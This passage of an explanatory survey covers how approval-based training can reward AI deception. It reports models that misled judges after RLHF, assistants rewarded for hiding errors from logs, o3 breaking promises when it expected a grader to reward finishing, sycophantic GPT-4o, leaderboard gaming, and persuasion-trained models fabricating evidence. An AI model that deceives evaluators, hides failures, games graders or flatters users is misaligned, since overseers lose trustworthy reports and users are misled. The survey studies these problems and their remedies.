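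The error count needs its own limit. Suppose one chatbot averages 4.5 out of 5 for warmth and makes 12 false claims per 100 replies, while another averages 4.2 and makes one. If the developer combines the two measures and gives errors little weight, the first chatbot would rank higher. It is safer to exclude any system with more than, say, two false claims per 100 replies and rank the rest.

Each test should also include questions about identity, worded in the various ways real users ask them. The grading instructions in *Disclosure By Design* (2026) distinguish claims to be human from ambiguous answers, such as a remark that identity is a complex philosophical question. Reporting ambiguous answers separately from clear disclosures prevents a system from improving its record by replacing lies with evasions. The designer should test the system with the same instructions it will have in use,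 since an assigned role can greatly change its answers.

Finally, judges should know that they are rating machines. When every candidate is a machine, any prejudice against AI should affect them all and leave their ranking much the same. Such prejudice matters more when a test compares a machine with a person.

### Measure what disclosure costs

Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri found signs of such a prejudice in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024). They had 230 people read judgments about moral dilemmas, guess whether a person or a language model had written each one, and say whether they agreed. Participants tended to prefer the models' judgments but agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI.

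This doesn't prove that the belief caused the disagreement, because someone who dislikes an answer may then decide that a machine wrote it. To measure the effect of disclosure, an experimenter has to control who learns the source.

One design uses only true labels. Half the judges, chosen at random, see who wrote each answer, and the other half see the same answers without labels. The texts themselves mustn't reveal the source. Suppose judges agree with the answers at these rates:

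| | No label | True label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by AI | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Answers by people | 64% | 66% | +2 points |

Labelling reduces agreement with the AI by 8 points and increases agreement with people by 2, so it shifts the comparison by 10 points against the AI. With 400 independent ratings in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be nearly as large as the shift, so the experimenter would need more ratings to measure it well.

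The judges without labels will still guess where each answer came from, so this design measures the effect of telling people, which is what an operator needs to know. The experimenter could isolate the effect of believing that an answer came from AI by assigning true and false labels at random. Because this deceives participants, the experimenter should get their consent to possible deception beforehand and tell them the truth afterwards.

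Readers can be justified in agreeing less with an answer once they learn that an AI wrote it. For example, a recommendation based on personal experience should lose force when the reader learns that the writer has had none. Questions with known answers help to separate justified caution from prejudice. Suppose that disclosure lowers approval of an AI's right answers from 80 to 76 per cent and of its wrong answers from 40 to 25 per cent. If half the answers are right, the share of correct verdicts still rises from 70 to 75.5 per cent.

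## Approval from judges who cannot check the answer

Asking judges whether an answer is good, instead of how human it sounds, works only if they can recognise a good answer. Often they can't, because people tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know, and a paid rater may have only a few minutes to check a long reply.

### From votes to a reward

Training a model on a reward model's predictions is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns either from verdicts on single replies, such as a thumbs-up, or from choices between two replies.

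For pairs, developers usually assume that each reply has a hidden score r and that

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the judge picks A half the time. If A leads by one point, the judge picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88 per cent. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the actual votes most likely.

Training a reward model on human votes treats every vote as evidence of how good the replies are. Suppose 73 per cent of voters prefer a wrong answer to a right one because it cites a made-up statistic. The reward model will score the wrong answer one point higher, and the votes contain no sign that this is a mistake.

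### What training did to judges' accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at misleading people. Most earlier researchers had built misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive or training it on malicious behaviour.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two separate runs, one using a reward model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other using a reward model trained on 38,716 pairwise votes from Arena's website.

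In the programming task, a second model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in its set, which averaged 34 tests. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people judged programs. Most people wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its set. This rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between judges (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

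The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. All judges earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and no judge saw the same question twice.

| | Reading, reward from evaluations of arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
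|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Error-approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but not noticeably more accurate. In the first reading run, judges ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

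The error-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they can't have risen just because training removed the blatant errors and left the subtle ones. Each comparison includes about 100 such questions, which makes the increases roughly three standard errors. Depending on the run, 71 to 90 per cent of the judges made more errors when judging the trained model, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. The judges didn't get lazy either, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The programming result is less secure than the others because it depends on only ten judges.

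### How the trained models misled people

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the flaw in its argument. The trained model stuck to its answer, quoted the passage selectively and made subtler errors of reasoning.

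The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests a judge had thought of. In one example, its program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent but failed the judge's first test. The trained model also avoided mistakes that judges looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. Its incorrect programs had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, which made them harder to follow, so judges had to rely more on their tests.

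Not all of these tactics count as deception in the sense used here. In the reading runs, a reward model trained on human verdicts favoured arguments that seemed right, so invented evidence spread because it was convincing. Similarly, the programming reward favoured code that passed the kind of test a judge would write. But nobody read the code during training, so the reward couldn't have favoured code because it confused people. Confusing code probably spread as Soubki and colleagues describe, by accompanying something that did earn the reward.

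Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the error-approval rate increased much less than in the main runs. So the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of that larger increase.

The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. The problem may also be hard to detect automatically. A classifier that uses a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model built to write them on command, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

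### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Wen's judges could see the whole answer but lacked the time or skill to check it. A judge may also not see everything the system did, as when an assistant runs commands on a computer and the judge reads only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that judging from partial information can reward concealment, and illustrated this with a software installation.

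The assistant installs a driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5, because the judge would also dislike the hiding.

If the second program doesn't appear in the log, either the assistant never tried to install it (1 point) or it tried, failed and hid the error (−5 points). A judge who considers these equally likely scores such a log at −2. A log with a visible failure scores −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the judge's score by 2 points but lowers the true score by 1.

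If the installation works half the time, the assistant's options have these average values:

| | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on the judge's preferences therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. It favours honest logging only if the judge is more than 83 per cent sure that a failure occurred when the log shows none.

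A judge's suspicion can also distort what training rewards. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the judge is 90 per cent sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after the driver and collect its 1 point, but this judge values the resulting log at −4.4. The judge values an open attempt at −2.5, so training favours a pointless attempt that shows the assistant is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and the first problem deceptive inflation. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best to the judge but is not truly the best must involve at least one of the two. Training on the votes directly, without a reward model, has the same problem.

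They also gave the training algorithm information about what the judge could not see. This produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases, though one of those successes was luck. It failed on the first example above because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the votes don't show how the judge values each case.

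The judge in this model is a formula with a fixed level of suspicion. A real supervisor who discovers one hidden failure will probably be more suspicious of the next log that reports no errors. The proof shows that there is a reward for concealment, but not how often commercial assistants respond to it.

### Doing what the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the o3 experiment mentioned earlier, which compared versions of the model from different stages of training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

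The researchers therefore gave the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences. They trained one copy of each version of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They didn't just state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise that it was being tested.

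Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a much larger gap in the late version.

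The late version already broke promises at about the same rate before it learned from the invented documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to do that. Believing that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour. A good score on an honesty test may therefore mean only that the model expects honesty to earn a good grade.

The models also adopted the grader's preferences in harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's summary of the work, gives a hand-picked example in which a user asked for a random odd number, stray text mentioned a grader that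 rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

None of these versions had received safety training, and the grader was a program instead of a person. The model also deceived the supervisor, not the grader. So the experiment shows that approval-seeking can lead a model to deceive someone other than its judge, but it isn't evidence of a model fooling the judge itself.

### Flattery that users liked

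Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people but also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed them on too much attention to short-term feedback.

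OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company's early assessment was that this addition and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula S = wQ + (1 − w)C, the new signal would have lowered w.

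The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in the trial liked it. The trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to partly train the model.

The update clearly flattered people. The thumbs-up votes plausibly caused this, but that is less certain because OpenAI had changed several things at once. The case is also weak evidence of deception. A user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may well believe it, but OpenAI didn't report how many false beliefs the update produced. The company has since said it will block a launch over problems like this even when user trials go well, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

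### Leaderboards built on preference

Developers also compete for approval on Arena's public leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

Submitting several copies of a model and publishing only the best score can raise the published score by luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is not meaningful, but a company that published only the second score would have gained 17 points. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high.

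Arena could remove the luck by ranking the chosen version using only new votes. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Training on Arena's data can help a model even more than choosing the best of several versions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from 0 to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test made from similar requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. Learning what Arena's visitors ask for, and how they like it presented, would have the same effect, so this result isn't evidence of deception.

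The best-known dispute concerns Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch announcement advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an experimental chat version, but the model that people could download was a different one. In April 2025 LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements are quoted in Willison, 2025). The rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and the model's full name included the word "Experimental". LMArena ranked the public version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

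LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that this version's replies were longer, had more formatting and often included emoticons. These are differences of style. Anyone who took 1417 as the downloadable model's score would have been wrong, but these accounts don't show that the experimental version told voters more falsehoods.

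### Reward checked answers and give raters tools

Wen's run on true correctness suggests fixing this by rewarding answers that someone has checked. Training this way made the models more accurate and led to much less misplaced approval. But it needs an answer key, and users may still find a correct answer hard to assess. The run did not reward the reading model's explanations, which were often so unconvincing that judges said they were unsure.

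A developer without a full answer key can check some answers thoroughly and have people rate the rest quickly. Lang and colleagues mention a similar mixture of a few expensive evaluations by people who see everything and many cheap ones by people who don't. In the installation example, the easiest remedy is to have a separate program check whether the software works and show the result to the judge, so that the assistant gains nothing by leaving a failure out of the log.

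Better tools can also help raters who already see everything. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

A tool protects judges only against the errors it can reveal. The programmers in Wen's study could run the code, but the trained model's faulty programs passed the tests the programmers wrote. A wider set of automatically generated tests would probably have caught more of these programs, if the developer had kept the tests out of training.

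### Let judges see the outcome before they rate

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a chatbot that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's features, while customers had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it.

Researchers trained two versions of a language model that advises customers on purchases. The first learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the second from ratings given after the customer had learned more about the purchase. A larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. As the first version trained, satisfaction rose while the real value of its advice fell. It falsely told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K, while the second version said that none did.

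Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in these two ways, about 100 for each. Liang and colleagues scored each result −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
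| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked both chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, but the average customer of the first one would have been better off buying nothing. This counts as deception because the false claims earned approval in training, although the judge in training was a model. On a separate set of tests outside shopping, the chatbot trained on later ratings made things up less often than the original model.

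The outcomes were also simulated during training, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. The simulation can contain mistakes without rewarding deception, provided that it ignores the chatbot's claims. Otherwise, if the chatbot falsely said a television had 8K resolution, the simulated television could have it.

It is easy to simulate whether a television has a certain feature, but much harder to simulate whether a course of study will lead to a good career. Some outcomes also stay hidden. People in the study who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so those ratings couldn't penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase.

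### Train for answers that a weaker checker can verify

A developer can also train a model to show its work in a form that a less capable checker can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. It earned a reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role, and wrong solutions when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

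Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. Training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to check. Wen's run on true correctness similarly produced unconvincing explanations.

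With this method, the helpful prover didn't become as accurate as a model trained only for correct answers, and the verifier needs an answer key to learn from. The experiment covered only simple maths, where a reader can check each step, so it isn't clear that a weak checker could verify a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis in the same way.

The training also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became less accurate at checking its solutions as training went on. A developer therefore has to make sure that users only get the model in its helpful role.

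### Adjust the votes for style

On a leaderboard, the organisers can estimate how much style affects votes and subtract it. They add a term to the formula for pairwise votes:

log-odds that A beats B = (r_A − r_B) + γ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

Here ℓ measures a feature such as length, and γ is how much that feature affects the votes. The organisers estimate γ from all the votes. Suppose A wins 62 per cent of its votes against B, a log-odds of 0.49. If A's longer replies account for 0.30 of that, 0.19 remains, and the adjusted win rate is about 55 per cent.

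Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang applied this method to Arena's votes in *Does Style Matter?* (2024), adjusting for length and the amount of formatting. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

The adjustment needs no new votes, but it covers only the features that somebody has measured. If the organisers count headings but not emoticons, a developer can add emoticons to attract votes. The adjustment can also remove credit that a reply deserves, since a reply may be longer because it explains more. It doesn't correct for false content either. If two replies have the same length and layout but one contains an invented statistic, the formula leaves the votes between them unchanged.

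## What maximizing persuasion does to accuracy

People who vote on two replies are trying to judge them, but participants in a persuasion study only report their own opinions. The persuader scores by changing those opinions, whether the arguments are true or false. Researchers who check the arguments separately can see how accuracy changes as persuasion improves.

### How a persuasion study works

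Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest such study in *Science* in December 2025. It involved 76,977 people and 19 language models. Participants rated a political position before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

Suppose average support rises from 50 to 61 among people who talked with the model and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The model's effect is then 10 points, because support would have risen by one point without it. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should differ only by chance in other respects. They also randomly varied the model's instructions among eight persuasion strategies, which let them compare strategies as well as models.

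GPT-4o listed every checkable claim in the models' messages, 466,769 in total, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also judged 198 of the messages, and their accuracy scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.84.

### More claims, and more of them wrong

The most persuasive strategy was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

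A smaller share of the models' claims were accurate when their instructions emphasised facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this emphasis and fewer than 10 with other strategies, but 62 per cent of its claims were accurate with the emphasis on facts, compared with 78 per cent without it. For GPT-4.5, the share was 56 per cent with the emphasis and 70 per cent without it in one experiment, and 72 and 82 per cent in another.

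Selecting replies had a similar but smaller effect. With two open Llama models, the researchers used the reward model described earlier to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts at every turn. This added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation, and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The reward model had no information about accuracy. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model probably selected for other persuasive features as well, unless the first few claims in a conversation persuade much more than later ones.

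Training on persuasive material doesn't always make a model less accurate. When the researchers trained the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points and persuasion hardly changed. On the other hand, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, so it isn't clear whether the two differences are related.

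Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations whose settings, such as the model and the strategy, they predicted to be most persuasive.

| | Average | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 0.9 inaccurate claims in an average conversation and 6.6 in one of the most persuasive. The most persuasive settings added about 16.5 claims per conversation, about a third of them inaccurate. Presumably a model that runs out of the best-known facts on a subject has to use less certain ones.

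### A model with instructions to make things up

Inaccurate claims may themselves persuade people, or they may be a by-product of whatever does. If people find false claims more convincing than true ones, selecting for persuasion directly favours false claims. If people are instead persuaded by the number of claims, errors may increase only because a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong.

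To test this, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use facts. Its persuasion was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also compared all their experimental settings, adjusting for the total number of claims, and found that settings with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

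These results deserve as much weight as the fall in accuracy, and they favour the by-product explanation. But the fabrication test was weak, because a rise of 2.51 points means only about one more false claim in every 40. A model that invented most of its evidence might have produced a different result.

The second analysis is also consistent with false claims being useful to a persuader. If only the total number of claims matters, a false claim works about as well as a true one, and a model that has run out of true claims can still become more persuasive by inventing more. False claims can also do a lot of harm even if they are only a by-product. If the error rate had stayed at 16 per cent, going from 5.6 to 22.1 claims per conversation would still have raised the number of false ones from 0.9 to 3.5.

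### Slowing the persuader down

Some of the same researchers later tested the effect of volume more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models were more persuasive than every group. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

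The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. The models were then no more persuasive than debaters who had studied and practised against them.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. This difference suggests that inaccurate claims also persuaded people.

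Slowing the models changed the number of claims they made, but short, slow messages also leave people more time to think of objections. Still, when the researchers included the numbers of claims and words in the same analysis, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that roughly halving the length of a model's replies did not weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, but removing facts and arguments did.

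Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasive force, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, and then its contents would hardly matter.

Newer models can make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reused the earlier design with GPT-5.6 Terra and counted 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 in the original experiments. Some of that increase comes from the instructions, because the new study used only the fact-based strategy, while the older figure covers all eight strategies. The older figure also includes many small models.

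### Prosecutors that invent evidence

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to shift a judge's belief. Unlike picking the best of 12 drafts, this changes the model itself. The cases came from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor, a small language model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B), received a list of the evidence and had three turns to convince the judge that the defendant was guilty. The judge, a larger model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B), reported a probability of guilt after each turn.

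The prosecutor's reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

Here μ₀ is the judge's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third turn, and f is a small bonus for using the right format. The reward did not depend on whether the evidence was real. The researchers could check the evidence afterwards without searching the web, because any witness, object or document not in the case file had to be invented.

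A neutral version of the judge started out 50 per cent sure of guilt, and a stubborn version started out 10 per cent sure. Against the stubborn judge, 100 steps of training raised the average belief shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger one, out of a possible 90. The judge therefore ended up about 96 per cent sure of guilt on average. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

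In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor's argument to the judge cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. The file contained neither, and no trial in the collection took place after 1913. The argument also included a claim that the evidence raised the probability of guilt to over 90 per cent.

Training against the more sceptical judge produced more fabrication. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor invented something in 73 per cent of games against the neutral judge and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. Training also more than doubled Qwen3-8B's fabrications when it played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles it had not been trained in.

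To find out which tactics worked, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games that the two models played under different instructions, adjusting for the instructions, the model and the case. The tactics associated with the largest shifts included giving false information, distorting real evidence and telling the judge what to believe. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts. The reward did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, so training could reinforce whichever ones the model found first.

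Wei and colleagues didn't adjust for the total number of claims, an adjustment that changed the result in the political experiments. Some of the apparent benefit of false information may therefore have come from giving the judge more evidence of any kind.

### Fabrications that a model accepts as true

Wei and colleagues also asked whether the prosecutors could recognise claims they had made up. They call an unsupported claim "deception" only when a model makes it despite being able to identify it as unsupported. Otherwise, they call it hallucination.

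They collected 100 fabricated claims each from the start, middle and end of training, then asked versions of the same model from each stage whether the claims were true. For some questions, they gave the model only the case file. For others, they interrupted it mid-argument and told it to answer truthfully for the court record.

Training made the model worse at spotting fabrications. Later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions did when both saw the same claims. Models also made more mistakes in the middle of an argument than when they saw only the file. Training also made the model's own fabrications cruder and easier to recognise as false.

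So some of the false evidence was not a lie in the everyday sense, though it can still be deception as defined earlier, which doesn't depend on intent. The models' failure to recognise fabrications is probably not the main reason they produce them either, since teaching them to detect fabrications almost perfectly hardly reduced their use of misleading tactics.

### Why falsehood paid at the Old Bailey

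In the political experiments, falsehood gave no benefit once the number of claims was accounted for, while in the trials false evidence seems to have been one of the best tactics. The most important difference is probably the judge. Wei's judge was a model instructed that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true". It had no case file to check the prosecutor's claims against, and following its instructions meant treating an invented confession as a real one.

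Under the instructions, the judge also had to update its belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose the stubborn judge starts at odds of 1 to 9. Two real pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to exist if the defendant is guilty, bring the odds to even. An invented confession, 50 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, then raises them to 50 to 1, or a 98 per cent probability of guilt. The stubborn judge was supposed to require decisive, corroborated proof, which a prosecutor with a weak file could provide only by making it up.

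The judge could identify fabrications when it had the case file, but it rewarded them during the games, when it did not. Wei and colleagues gave the file to the same Qwen model after the games and used it to count the fabrications. In a sample of 30 games, human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of its verdicts on misleading tactics.

There is little sign that people in the political experiments caught false claims, though they could have used their own knowledge or looked something up. In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

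A better explanation may be the supply of true claims. A prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, while a model arguing about housing or tax can draw on almost everything ever published about the subject, so it can argue for much longer before it needs to invent anything. Political questions also rarely depend on a single fact the way a trial can depend on a confession, so inventing one helps less.

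The strength of the selection also differed. One instruction to fabricate changed about one claim in 40, whereas 100 steps of reinforcement learning repeatedly rewarded whatever had worked on this particular judge. A fair comparison would require testing the trained prosecutors on human jurors. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated judge may not respond as people would.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

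In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win an audience's preference when writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people who chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

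GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading content. The table gives the share of messages that it flagged.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
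| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Relative increases look large when the starting rate is low. With the first method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57.1 per cent, but only by 0.52 percentage points, or about five more pitches among the 1,024 test products. The trained model also gained almost no advantage, winning 50.08 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version.

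By contrast, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent after training, while the model became slightly more popular, winning 52.4 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version. So training on an audience's preferences doesn't always make a model less accurate, even when nobody in the audience can see the source.

If each rate comes from one message for each of the 1,024 test items, most of the changes are within about one and a half standard errors of zero. With the second method, Qwen's increase on social media is about four standard errors and Llama's decrease is about two, but each of the other changes could be noise. Still, nine of the study's ten measures rose, counting populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which would be unlikely if training had no effect. The ten measures come from only two models, though, so they aren't independent.

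El and Zou also showed real people 925 pairs of sales pitches by Llama. People preferred the pitch from the model trained on winners and comments 56.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.60 per cent of that model's pitches as misleading. Even if every flagged pitch had won, this would have added at most 1.3 points to an even split. Most of the 6.2-point advantage must therefore have come from something else, unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches.

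The individual examples also vary in how much they would help persuade a reader. A trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A shopper might well like that detail. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78. That change seems unlikely to make anyone prefer the post. It looks more like an error that accompanied a vivid, specific style, as irrelevant traits did in the experiments of Soubki and colleagues.

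### What the judge leaves unchecked

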